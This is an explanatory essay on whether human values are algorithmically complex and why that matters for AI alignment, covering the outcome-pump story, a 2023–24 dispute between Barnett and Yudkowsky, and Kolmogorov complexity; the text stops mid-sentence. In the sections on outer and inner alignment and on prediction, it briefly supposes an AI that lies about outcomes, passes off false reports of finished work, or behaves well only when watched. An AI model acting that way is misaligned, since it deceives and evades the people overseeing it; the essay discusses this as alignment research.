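# Complex human values and the difficulty of AI alignment: the argument from absolute complexity and the argument from pointing

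## Where the dispute over complex values comes from

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence systems that pursue what people want them to pursue. Many who work on it hold that human values are complex, meaning that no short description covers everything people care about, and they infer that advanced AI will be hard to align. According to *But exactly how complex and fragile*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the traditional reasoning is that it is hard to write down what kind of future we want, and that most futures that fit a slightly wrong description will be worthless. At least two separate arguments lead from the complexity of values to the difficulty of alignment, and people in the debate have often treated them as one. Participants keep returning to a story that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published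 in 2007.

### The outcome pump

In Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a person in a wheelchair watches a building burn with their aged mother inside. They own an Outcome Pump, a device containing a time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The pump has no mind and can't take instructions in English, so its owner sets it by giving each possible outcome a probability of reset, a setting Yudkowsky calls the future function.

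Suppose the pump resets time in 99% of cases when a coin lands heads and in 1% of cases when it lands tails. Heads then stands 1% of the time and tails 99% of the time, so even odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails. In general, the final chance of an outcome is proportional to its ordinary chance multiplied by one minus its reset probability. An owner who wants as much of something as possible can set lower reset probabilities for larger amounts. With a machine that dispenses money, a reset probability of 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100 multiplies the odds of $100 relative to $10 by ten. The owner does not need to know the largest sum the machine could produce. However, if the owner asks for something too improbable, the pump breaks before it happens.

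The person in the story holds up a photograph of the mother's head and shoulders, uses the pump's pattern matching to pick out the rest of her body, and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her shattered body high into the air and away from the centre, which satisfies the setting. The pump also has a regret button, and every future function makes a reset almost certain if anyone presses it. This doesn't help either, because a burning beam crushes the person before they can reach the button.

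Suppose the owner tries again and rules out futures in which the building's materials scatter too widely. This time the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each patch records one judgement about one course of events, and Yudkowsky compares the growing list to programming a chess machine by writing down a move for every possible position. He argues that the original wish looked safe because a decent rescuer never considers blowing up the building, so the person making the wish never thinks to forbid it. He draws a parallel with biology, where some early theorists expected that selection for small populations would lead animals to restrain their breeding. When experimenters imposed that selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, which had not occurred to the theorists because they would never have chosen it.

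The person wanted the mother alive, unburned, and not terrified by the rescue. They would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but would rather keep the dog. Yudkowsky goes on to harder cases, in which saving her would mean the death of a convicted murderer or the loss of every surviving copy of a Bach fugue, or in which she has only eighteen months to live anyway. A human brain is finite, so some finite description must cover all the judgements its owner would make about such cases. He concludes that this description is still long, and that neither happiness nor reproductive fitness can replace it. "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality," he writes. A genie is safe only if it shares the values that led to the wish, and nobody would need to word a wish for such a genie.

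The story illustrates how a few precise physical conditions, such as distance from a point or whether a building is intact, fail to capture what someone wants, but it gives no estimate of how long an adequate description would be. A reader could accept every step of the story and still think that a cleverer kind of description might be short.

### From the pump to AI

The pump's future function resembles a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for the outcomes an agent prefers. People who worried about advanced AI in those years often imagined that programmers would write down a utility function and a powerful machine would push the world toward whatever scored highest. *Value is complex and fragile*, a 2012 retelling of the pump story, advised readers to imagine an advanced AI as an Outcome Pump instead of a super-butler. Nate Soares of MIRI used a different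 fable in a 2017 talk. In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps going until the room floods. Soares called this fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI, because Mickey's instruction left out nearly everything else he cared about.

Worries of this kind also draw on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If it is true, a brilliant machine could have making paperclips as its only goal. But the thesis doesn't settle how hard it would be to build a machine with good goals. *Complexity of value*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, explains that if doing the right thing were scarcely harder to encode than making diamonds, building a nice AI might not be especially hard, however many nasty ones were possible. The argument that it is hard therefore needs the further claim that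 human values are complex, which would mean that niceness takes a lot of work to specify.

Developers train a present-day language model in two broad stages rather than writing a utility function into it. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. In post-training, developers shape its behaviour, for example by training it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Much post-training uses reward, a score for the model's output, to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Through both stages the model acquires a world model, which is what it has learned about how the world works, including concepts such as "mother", "rescue" and "harm".

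An AI system could fail to acquire human values in two ways. Outer alignment concerns whether the objective that developers train on matches what they want. A reward that gives the same score to false and true reports of finished work is not outer aligned. Inner alignment concerns whether the trained system pursues that objective. Even with a faultless reward, a model might learn to please whoever is watching and behave differently when nobody is. Both terms were introduced after the outcome pump thought experiment.

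### Predicting, specifying and acting

An AI might do three things with human values, and much of the later quarrel came from sliding between them.

An AI system might predict human values. Shown the exploding building, for example, it could tell that people would be horrified. It might also supply a specification of those values that people could use to reliably judge how good any outcome is. Or it might act on human values, so that they determine what it does when it has a choice.

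Prediction does not guarantee a usable specification. Matthew Barnett points out in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that an AI that knows exactly what people would say about an outcome might lie about it or keep silent. Prediction also does not guarantee that a system will act on what it predicts. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda illustrated this with human beings, who have worked out that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but have not concluded that contraceptives are abhorrent. Even a perfect function for rating outcomes could be stored on a disk while a machine pursued something else. And a system could in principle behave well even if nobody had extracted such a function from it.

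The task of producing the specification is usually called value identification, and Barnett thought people had lost sight of it.

### The exchange of 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023, and it handled everyday requests with considerable common sense. Barnett offers a rough caricature of the standard argument that followed. In his version, critics of MIRI said that Yudkowsky had expected AI to have trouble understanding what people mean, and that GPT-4 had shown he was wrong. People at MIRI replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to care about them.

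On 27 September 2023 the video channel Rational Animations released an animated version of the story, *The hidden complexity of wishes*, which presented the pump as an illustration of why it is hard to specify human values to a powerful optimizer.

Barnett's post appeared on 5 October. He agreed that MIRI had never predicted that AI would fail to understand human values, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about them. He argued that MIRI had also expected specification to be hard, and that GPT-4's answers to questions about good and bad outcomes had made it look easier. He cited MIRI's own documents as evidence of what it had expected. Soares had written in a 2016 paper that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task, and Arbital's page on value identification listed the complexity of value as a central difficulty that its writers foresaw. These passages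 support Barnett's claim that MIRI regarded specification as a problem in its own right. They do not show that MIRI thought it was the larger problem, and Barnett himself quotes Soares as having long held that most of the alignment problem lies in pointing powerful cognition at anything at all.

Many readers nevertheless took the post to say that MIRI had expected AI to misunderstand human values. Barnett put a disclaimer at the top, and a year later he blamed the misreading on his own careless wording.

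In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note above the original story. He wrote that people were misrepresenting it as proof that he and MIRI had once thought it very difficult to get a superintelligence to understand or predict human values. He called that reading obviously false and noted that the central example contains no AI. According to Yudkowsky, the story is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, roughly the length of the shortest program that would capture them. That complexity matters to a larger argument because it affects how complex a thing one would have to get a superintelligence to want.

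Not everyone accepted this. One reader, reviewing Barnett's post, called it implausible to deny that the story is a parable about AI, and the retellings of 2012 and 2023 show how natural it had been to read it that way. On prediction, though, the text supports Yudkowsky. The pump has no beliefs, so it cannot fail by misunderstanding anyone. It fails because of what its owner managed to put into the future function. The charge in the note therefore does not apply to the story, but Barnett's complaint still stands, since putting one's wishes into a function is a matter of specification.

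Barnett replied in the comments under the story in October 2024. Unsure whether the note was meant for him, he repeated that he had never accused MIRI of predicting a failure of understanding. He asked what role the complexity of values played in the larger argument, and why it was raised at all if it had nothing to do with the difficulty of getting an AI to care. If the problem was that it is hard to get an AI to care about something complex, he argued, then a working function that rates outcomes ought to help, because the AI would only have to care about that function. Yudkowsky answered that even a perfect evaluator of this kind would not change the complexity of what has to end up inside the AI, and that nobody has a way of getting an AI to point at anything. He also objected to Barnett calling the problem in the story one of outer alignment, because someone else had coined the term years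 afterwards and he did not think outer and inner alignment could be cleanly separated. Barnett said he had meant the term only as a description.

Another commenter then suggested that the discussion involved two different arguments, and set them out premise by premise. Both begin from the claim that human values are algorithmically complex. The argument from absolute complexity is that an AI is unlikely to get our values, because the process that gives it values makes complex ones improbable and we do not know how to steer that process toward anything specific. The argument from pointing is that the more complex our values are, the harder it is to pick them out for an AI, and so the more work alignment takes.

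Barnett's objection applies to the argument from pointing. Someone who has a function that reliably rates outcomes can pick out human values by referring to that function, however complex it is. The argument from absolute complexity has no premise about picking out values, so someone who holds it can accept that such a function exists and still ask how an AI would come to want what the function rates highly.

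## What algorithmic complexity measures

Both arguments assume that human values are algorithmically complex. The term comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s, and most people now call the measure Kolmogorov complexity.

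### The shortest program

Take two strings that begin like this:

01010101010101010101010101010101...
11010001101110100101100011110010...

Suppose one string alternates between 0 and 1 for a million digits, and another records a million tosses of a fair coin. A program that prints "01" half a million times produces the first string and takes a few hundred bits at most. The shortest program that produces the second is almost certainly not much shorter than one that contains the digits themselves, which takes about a million bits.

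The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here U is a universal machine (a computer that can run any program), p is a program for U, and |p| is the length of p in bits. K(x) is therefore the length of the shortest program that outputs x and stops.

A series of coin tosses almost never has a short program, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. There are 2^n strings of n binary digits, but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n−10 bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

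The definition also covers functions. *Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines* (2019) defines the complexity of a function as the length of the shortest program that computes it or, if its values are real numbers, approximates it to any desired precision. This is the version that applies to human values written as a utility function.

Visible detail is a poor guide to algorithmic complexity. The Mandelbrot set shows new detail at every magnification, yet a very simple rule generates all of it. Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* points out that a small piece of the set can be more complex than the whole, because a program that generates the piece must specify both the rule and the piece's exact location.

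### The choice of language

The shortest program for x in Lisp will usually differ in length from the shortest one in Python. The invariance theorem limits how much this matters. For any two universal machines or general-purpose programming languages, U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter, which is a program in one language that runs programs written in another. Putting a Python interpreter written in Lisp in front of the shortest Python program for x gives a Lisp program for x. This program is as long as the Python program plus the interpreter, and the interpreter is the same for every x. Swapping the two languages proves the other half.

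The constant becomes negligible for long enough strings, and mathematicians usually ignore it. Kolmogorov was willing to ignore it for particular texts too. *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) quotes his 1965 paper, where he supposed that any reasonable choices of language would give estimates differing by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. On that assumption, the complexity of *War and Peace* is a definite number for practical purposes.

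But this depends on the languages being "reasonable". The theorem sets no upper limit on c, which can be arbitrarily large for a badly chosen pair of languages. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to build such a pair by altering an ordinary language so that one very short program outputs some chosen string. The altered language can still compute everything the original could, but the chosen string is now simple. The same method can reverse which of two strings is simpler.

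Because human values are a single finite object, someone could define a language in which one keyword returns the correct rating of any outcome. Human values would be about as simple as anything can be in that language. But the interpreter would contain all the information, and anyone translating the keyword into ordinary Python would have to write it out. Calling human values complex therefore requires assuming a standard language that does not already have them built in.

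Nobody has a fully satisfactory rule for choosing the standard. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the problem unsolved and notes that choosing a machine amounts to choosing an encoding scheme, where it is easier to argue that one option is natural. If Kolmogorov's guess of hundreds of bits is right, the remaining ambiguity would undermine a claim that human values take 500 bits but hardly affect a claim that they take a million.

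### Why nobody can compute it

We cannot find K(x) by running every program in order of length and stopping at the first that outputs x, because some programs run forever and no general method can identify those in advance.

No program can compute the algorithmic complexity K of every string. Suppose a million-bit program could. A second program could use it to go through all strings in order and output the first with complexity above two million bits. The second program adds just a short search loop to the first, so it is only slightly longer than a million bits. But no program of two million bits or fewer can output that string, so the million-bit program cannot exist.

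Upper bounds on K(x) are easy to find, because K(x) is at most the length of any program that outputs x. A compressed copy of x together with its decompressor is one such program. Better compression lowers the bound, but there is no general method for determining whether the bound equals K(x).

A short program that prints a string proves that the string is simple, but complexity is harder to prove. Chaitin showed that, for any consistent system of axioms, there is some level of complexity that the system cannot prove any particular string exceeds. Arbital accepts that nobody can prove that a tiny program for printing *Romeo and Juliet* doesn't exist. Finding one would still be astonishing, because the first trillion programs can print at most a trillion of the vastly greater number of possible texts. Anyone who claims that human values are complex likewise has to rely on indirect evidence.

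### Absolute and relative complexity

The conditional complexity of x given y is

K(x|y) = min { |p| : U(p, y) = x }

K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. The length of y does not count. If y is x, a few bits are enough, because the program only has to copy its input. If y has nothing to do with x, it does not help. K(x|y) is never more than a constant above K(x), the complexity of x without y, since a program can always ignore y.

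In the dispute over values, absolute complexity is K(x), given only a standard programming language. Relative complexity is K(x|y), where y is some other information, such as an AI's world model.

A novel of a million characters takes eight million bits to write out at eight bits a character, and good compression might reduce that to two or three million. But if a program that prints the novel has access to a catalogue with the full text of a billion books, including this one, a thirty-bit number can identify the novel, because thirty bits distinguish 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, possibilities. The program also needs a short routine to look the number up. The novel's absolute complexity is therefore in the millions of bits, while its complexity relative to the catalogue is about thirty bits.

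A thirty-bit number can identify a novel only with the catalogue it refers to. A program that had to produce the novel without the catalogue would need to include the text, so the short number doesn't make the novel itself any simpler.

The saving also depends on what the catalogue leaves out. Jorge Luis Borges imagined a Library of Babel containing every possible book, and a very short program could print that library. But if each book has a million characters from an alphabet of 32, the library holds 2^5,000,000 books, so an entry number has to be five million bits long, as many bits as it takes to write out the novel. The billion-book catalogue helps because it already contains a lot of information, in that it includes this novel and excludes nearly every other string of characters.

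A language model can serve as the catalogue. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of performance on it. Their conditional version gives the program free access to a model's weights, the numbers that a neural network stores as a result of training. The difference between the two is how much information the model contains about the task:

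I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

T is the task, δ the level of performance and θ the weights. To solve school mathematics problems with 90% accuracy, a program written from scratch would have to parse English, plan a solution and carry it out, so it would presumably be very long. With a pretrained model, programs for tasks like this can be short, often just a few kilobytes.

Like K, these quantities can only be bounded from above, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues report the lengths of programs they managed to find. Their standard language is Python with all its software libraries, and the library code doesn't count toward a program's length. This is sensible for their purpose, but it also shows how much complexity a choice of language can leave out of the measurement. Unlike Kolmogorov's definition, theirs allows approximate success, which suits human values better because a function could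 be useful without matching our judgements in every case.

### The simplicity prior

A prior is the set of probabilities someone gives to hypotheses before looking at the evidence. The simplicity prior gives a hypothesis a weight of about 2^-K, where K is the length in bits of its shortest description, so each extra bit halves the weight.

One way to arrive at this rule is to choose a computer program by tossing a coin for each bit, with heads for 1 and tails for 0. The chance that the tosses produce one particular ten-bit program is 2^-10. To keep the chances of all the programs from adding up to more than one, no valid program may be the beginning of another. Mathematicians call programs that meet this condition prefix-free, and they usually define K with them.

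| Shortest description | Weight | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 2^-10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 bits | 2^-100 | 8 × 10^-31 |
| 1,000,000 bits | 2^-1,000,000 | 10^-301,030 |

A hundred bits is only about twelve characters of ordinary text, but a target that complex already has far too little weight for us to expect to find it by luck.

The constant in the invariance theorem has a larger effect here than it did on K. Adding a constant to K multiplies the weight by a constant factor, so a difference of 300 bits between two languages multiplies or divides a weight by about 10^90. The weight in the middle row of the table therefore means very little until we choose a language, but the weight in the bottom row would be extremely small in any reasonable language.

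The weight 2^-K also counts only the shortest program, whereas Solomonoff's theory of prediction adds up the weights of all the programs that fit the evidence. *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* gives an example where this changes the prediction. One program of four bits predicts that the next digit is 0, and three programs of five bits predict that it is 1. The shortest program has a weight of 1/16, but the other three have a combined weight of 3/32, so Solomonoff's method gives 1 the higher probability. The discrepancy is limited for complete outputs, because the total weight of all the programs that print x stays within a constant factor of 2^-K(x), so 2^-K is good enough as a rough guide.

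The No Free Lunch theorems show that if every possible problem is equally likely, all learning methods do equally well on average, so a method that favours simple hypotheses has no advantage. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) reply in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that the interesting problems have structure, which makes them compressible, and that a bias toward simplicity lets one method succeed on all of them. Their argument is about how a learner should weigh hypotheses, and it leaves open the empirical question of whether the training of actual AI systems follows anything like a simplicity prior.

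### Running time, discovery and learning

K does not depend on how long a program runs. One example from Arbital is a program that prints 3↑↑↑3 ones and stops. The arrows denote repeated exponentiation, and the number is a tower of exponents made of more than seven trillion threes. The program is short, so its output has low complexity, but no physical computer could finish printing it. A much longer program that contains the results of a million coin tosses can print them in a moment.

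The ordinary definition of algorithmic complexity counts the length of a program but not its running time, which computer scientists study separately as computational complexity. So a short formula for good outcomes would make human values simple, even if evaluating it took longer than the age of the universe. Some measures combine length and running time. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff mention one by Leonid Levin that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program.

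A short description can also be very hard to find. Cryptographers use generators that stretch a secret key of, say, 128 bits into a long stream of digits that looks like coin tosses. A million digits from such a generator have low complexity, since the generator and the key reproduce them all. Someone who sees only the digits may have no better method than to try the keys one by one, and there are about 3 × 10^38 of them. A genuine record of coin tosses has high complexity, but its description is easy to find because one can just copy out the record. The failed patches in Yudkowsky's story of the outcome pump show that an adequate short setting is hard to find by hand. The stronger claim that no short setting exists needs further support.

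Ease of learning is more closely connected to complexity. One commenter under the story objected to the note Yudkowsky added in 2024, which separates the complexity of human values from the difficulty of predicting them. The commenter wrote that algorithmic complexity is precisely analogous to the difficulty of learning to predict, and that it is always relative to a prior.

For one idealised learner, the complexity of a rule provably limits the number of mistakes made in learning it. Suppose the learner has to answer a series of yes-or-no questions, and a fixed rule with complexity K determines the right answers. The learner starts with the simplicity prior over all possible rules, answers each question by weighted vote, and discards every rule that turns out wrong. Whenever the vote is mistaken, the discarded rules held at least half of the remaining weight. The weights added up to at most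 one at the start, so after m mistakes at most 2^-m is left. The true rule is never discarded, and its weight is 2^-K, so m cannot exceed K. For a rule of 100 bits, the learner makes at most 100 mistakes.

The same proof works for other priors. If a learner starts by giving the true rule a weight of w, it makes at most log2(1/w) mistakes. A learner whose earlier experience has already given the rule a weight of one in a thousand will make fewer than ten, even if the rule would take a million bits to write in Python. The limit depends on how complex the rule is relative to what the learner already has. This is consistent with a 2023 finding by Zhou and colleagues, cited by Vergara-Browne and colleagues, that 1,000 examples were enough to make a pretrained language model follow instructions well.

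So the commenter is right that a prior has to be named. Choosing a language is much like choosing a prior, since a language gives each rule a weight of 2^-K, and a weight of w corresponds to a description of log2(1/w) bits. The commenter also objected that the story relies on a nonsensical prior, that of an evil genie who speaks English. That is unfair, because the pump in the story accepts no English. But neither the story nor the note specifies another language in which to measure human values, so the complaint that the quantity is underspecified is partly justified.

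Complexity is an imperfect measure of how hard a rule is to learn. The idealised learner consults every possible program, which no real learner can do. It would predict the cryptographic stream after a modest number of mistakes, while any practical learner would keep guessing. The proof also limits only the number of mistakes, not the number of examples needed to learn the whole rule. If most of a million-bit rule concerns situations that never come up during learning, a learner can soon predict almost perfectly without learning anything about that part of the rule. Its answers in those situations will then come from its prior.

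The proof also doesn't cover a system's goals. K is a property of the function, so it is the same whether a machine uses that function to predict people's judgements or to choose its own actions. A learner that predicts gets a correction after each wrong answer, and those corrections supply the information it lacked. To extend the result to an AI's goals, one would have to show that training corrects them just as reliably.

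## Whether human values are complex

The argument from absolute complexity and the argument from pointing share their first two steps, which the commenter who distinguished the two arguments labelled A1 and A2. A1 is the claim that if you try to specify what you want by hand, you fail. A2 is the conclusion that what you want is algorithmically complex. If "complex" only means hard to write down, as it does in *But exactly how complex and fragile*, A2 just repeats A1. In the algorithmic sense, A2 is a much stronger claim, because it rules out every short program, including those nobody has thought of.

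### From failed attempts to complexity

People can miss a short rule for centuries. Astronomers predicted the positions of the planets using circles moving on circles for well over a thousand years before Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses. An astronomer in 1500 would have been wrong to take the many adjustments to those models as proof that planetary motion has no simple description.

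Failed attempts to write human values as a one-page program are still evidence that the values are too complex for one. If they are too complex, every attempt will fail. If an adequate one-page program does exist, the attempts so far would all have failed with some probability f. By Bayes' rule, the failures multiply the odds in favour of complexity by 1/f. If people would have had a 90% chance of finding the program by now, f is 0.1 and the odds rise tenfold. If they would have had only a 1% chance, f is 0.99 and the odds barely change.

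Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to the forum LessWrong, thinks the evidence that human values are complex is weak. He points out that the number of utility functions simple enough to code by hand is enormous, so it means little that we can't easily think of a good one. A page of 2,000 characters at eight bits each can be filled in about 10^4,816 ways. But people don't search at random, and some have searched hard. Another participant replied that utilitarians have had sixty years and still have no theory precise enough to code. They lack, for example, a formal test for whether a physical process is a pleasure or a pain. Dai answered that until recently hardly any of them had a reason to look for one.

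A1 could also be true of a simple goal. A commenter under *Complexity of value* imagines that all humans are certain they want as much diamond as possible and nothing else, and thinks they would still be far from ready to commit irrevocably to one concrete specification. People can fail to specify even a simple goal because they are unsure of its details. So A2 needs support from what human values contain and where they came from.

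### A list that doesn't reduce

*Complexity of value*, which Yudkowsky and others last updated in April 2016, states the thesis that an AI's preferences would have to contain a large amount of data if it had to do the right things without further observing people or taking their advice after it was built. The thesis does not rule out a "meta" solution, in which the AI is instructed to study people and work out what they want.

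The entry's main evidence is a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake. It includes life, health, pleasure, truth, friendship, just distribution, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. One way to shorten the list would be to say that freedom matters only because it makes people happy. The entry tests this claim with an imagined AI that cares only about happiness. Such an AI might well give people more freedom while it had little power, but with a great deal of power it would abandon freedom and instead create a vast number of brains set to maximum happiness, because that yields more happiness overall. Anyone who objects to that outcome values something besides happiness.

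The list takes less than a thousand characters of English, yet the entry claims that nobody could encode it in one page of Python. The English version is short because it uses words like "friendship", which an English speaker already understands but a Python interpreter does not. *Complexity of value* illustrates this with an imaginary attempt to explain worthwhile happiness to an AI. The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After a correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulation. Told that relationships should be real, it asks what makes a relationship good. Each reply gives the AI a fact that it couldn't have derived from the earlier ones.

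A defender of simplicity can reply that a simple principle might generate all these facts, as a short rule generates the endless detail of the Mandelbrot set. The entry argues that there are far fewer short programs than long strings, so most strings can't be compressed much, and we should expect attempts to reduce values to a simple principle to fail. This argument is weak on its own because it applies to strings picked at random. Ordinary English text can be compressed to a fraction of its length, and much of mathematics follows from a few axioms. To apply the argument to human values, someone would first have to show that they are more like random strings than like mathematics.

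The entry contrasts values with factual reasoning, which has a simple core of preferring hypotheses that are simpler and that match the evidence. Natural selection shaped human brains to find fruit and avoid snakes, and because of that core the same brains could later work out how rockets move. If values have no such core, an AI that behaves well on several kinds of moral problem may go wrong on the next kind. One could test this consequence of the thesis, but the entry doesn't report a test.

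A separate difficulty is that a short program for human values might exist but take too long to run. *Complexity of value* considers a machine of perhaps 100 states that picks out something close to human values by rerunning entire evolutionary histories, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one resembles humanity. If such a machine is possible, human values have a short program and K is small. Levin's measure, which also counts running time, would barely change this, since even 10^100 steps add only 332 bits. The entry therefore restricts its claim to viable and acceptable ways of building AI, which excludes a machine that needs impossible computing power and destroys whole species of thinking beings. A2 needs a similar restriction, because the evidence concerns only programs that people could run and can't rule out a short program that needs too much computation.

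### What evolution left behind

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter* explains why human values might be complex. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, including copies in relatives, a measure biologists call inclusive genetic fitness. An animal could in principle have fitness as its only goal. It would eat because it knew food was necessary for reproduction, and would have no interest in sex with contraception. Humans have other goals, since they invented contraception and enjoy chocolate and Bach.

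Yudkowsky attributes the complexity of human values to the way brains evolved. Brains learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. Sugar eaten in autumn becomes fat that helps an animal survive the winter, mate in spring and have offspring in summer. No early brain could follow that chain, but a sweet taste could reward eating an apple immediately, so genes for a sweet tooth spread. Brains also evolved rewards for building nests, driving off competitors, helping siblings and forming alliances. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get these same rewards. Replacing the rewards with a single goal of fitness would have required redesigning the brain all at once, which natural selection doesn't do. It would also have required a concept of natural selection, which no human had until less than two centuries ago.

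In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) describes the same mechanism in terms of substitutes for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry that would otherwise kill it. Since dangers and opportunities differ, an animal would presumably need many such substitutes.

The essay gives a reason to expect that people have many separate drives. The only principle it gives us reason to expect behind those drives is fitness, which people plainly don't pursue. It doesn't measure the drives, and its phrase "thousand shards of desire" is a figure of speech.

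Dai doubts that the argument shows that human values are complex. He accepts that evolution left us with complex feelings and habits, but thinks that after enough reflection we might dismiss most of them as mere behaviour. For example, he gets bored and sometimes wishes he didn't, and he can't find a clear reason to count boredom as something to preserve. If he is right, a person could have simple values even if their evolved motives are complex.

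Other participants disagreed. One replied that many desires would survive reflection, because someone who wants varied experiences or wants to protect their family will also want to keep wanting these things. Another commenter observed that beliefs can sustain themselves in the same way, which is a poor reason to keep them. Another reply was that simple values require a cleanly designed mind governed by one explicit goal, while human brains are full of accidental detail. Expecting a simple summary of all that detail is like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner. But some of the detail, such as how easily a person becomes addicted to gambling, is surely irrelevant to what they value, and Dai asked for an argument that a substantial part of the rest is relevant.

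Dai partly conceded the reply about utilitarianism, which is supposed to be among the simplest moral theories. A utilitarian has to decide whether two identical copies of a mind count twice, whether to maximise the total or the average, and whether a program feels more pleasure when it stores a larger number in memory. Each choice changes which future is best. Dai granted that this might be enough to show that we are unlikely to get the right values by accident or by writing them in by hand. But he added that it makes all values complex, whereas the evolutionary argument was supposed to show that human values are more complex than, for example, a pleasure-maximiser's.

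### Whether ethics has a formula

Moral philosophers doubted that values could be written down long before anyone applied those doubts to AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* traces the doubts to Aristotle, who thought that moral generalisations hold only "for the most part". In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) argues against the picture of a good person as someone who deduces what to do by applying universal rules to the facts. If you try to reduce your moral outlook to a code, he writes, then however subtle the code is, cases will inevitably turn up in which applying it mechanically strikes you as wrong, even though you haven't changed your mind.

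That is close to A1, but it is doubtful support for A2. McDowell denies that any universal formula captures a moral outlook, while A2 requires that such a formula exists and is long. He also relies on Wittgenstein's discussion of following a rule, which starts from the instruction "add 2". A pupil might continue the series correctly up to 1000 and then write 1004 and 1008, sincerely believing that he is going on in the same way. Nothing he did before 1000 ruled this out. But "add 2" is about as simple as a rule can be, and since the argument applies to it as well as to kindness, we can't use the argument to determine which of them is complex.

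The opposite position fits A2 better. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, describe how ordinary facts can reverse a moral judgement and then reverse it again. We hear that someone broke a promise and think it wrong, learn that it saved a life and think it right, then learn that many more people died as a result and think it wrong again. Some philosophers hold that wrong actions share no pattern when described without moral words. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out Jackson, Pettit and Smith's case against this view. They argue that a person who has met only finitely many examples of wrongdoing can still judge new cases, and that the best explanation is that the person has picked up a pattern. That pattern may be enormously complex and may consist of alternatives, so that every wrong action has feature F1, F2 or F3.

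If this is correct, people can learn and use a moral pattern without being able to state it. A1 and A2 would then both be true. Tsu defends the other side with Jay Garfield's objection that a pattern has to be short and clear for creatures like us to learn it. Nobody has produced a short, clear pattern even for the word "game", so Tsu thinks we may reasonably doubt that there is one. But people learn to recognise faces without being able to say how, and an artificial neural network can learn the same skill in the form of millions of numbers. A learner needs enough information to determine the pattern, either from birth or from experience.

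### How much the genome can hold

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record:

3.1 × 10^9 × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10^9 bits ≈ 775 megabytes

Any values that a baby inherits through DNA must fit in much less than this space, because the same DNA also builds the liver and the immune system, and long stretches of it are repetitive. The figure is a bound on relative complexity, since DNA produces a child only with the help of a living cell and a womb.

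An upper bound of 6.2 billion bits is compatible with A2, which would be true even at a thousandth of that. Some people think the real number is far smaller. One forum commenter guessed that inborn human values require at most 1,000 components, and probably fewer than 100, each about as complex as a very fuzzy face detector. The commenter thinks that alignment has a fairly simple core, though not as simple as that of intelligence. If we assume for illustration that a crude face detector takes a kilobyte, 1,000 of them take eight million bits and 100 take 800,000. Even a target of 800,000 bits is far too complex for anyone to hit by luck under a simplicity prior. But the low estimate would make it more feasible to write the components out, since programmers routinely write programs of that length.

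The genome bound leaves out everything people acquire after conception, such as their views on freedom of speech. A twenty-year-old has been awake for about seven million minutes. If experience adds just one bit to their values each minute, that comes to seven million bits, nearly as much as the thousand face detectors.

Another forum writer puts the inborn part lower still, at dozens to hundreds of lines of code for the brain's reward function, and puts an adult's preferences at millions of bits or more. The writer compares this to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. Its reward is one point for a win, minus one for a loss and nothing for a draw, but its learned judgements of which positions are good contain millions of bits. The analogy is inexact because AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so the rules of chess, the training program and a record of its random choices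 are enough to reproduce those judgements. Their algorithmic complexity may therefore be modest, although reproducing them takes a lot of computation. A child, however, learns from parents, a language and a culture, which a program could not regenerate from the genome.

*My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* claims that human value formation "is not that complex". This claim is compatible with A2 because it is about the process that forms values, and a simple process can turn rich experience into complex values. The claim would matter to someone who planned to repeat that process in an AI instead of writing down the values it produces.

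### Values that follow from other values

An adult's values may also contain fewer independent facts than a list of them suggests. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, flatly denies that human values are irreducibly complex. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He infers this from things that nearly everyone values, such as health. On his account, the value of an outcome o is

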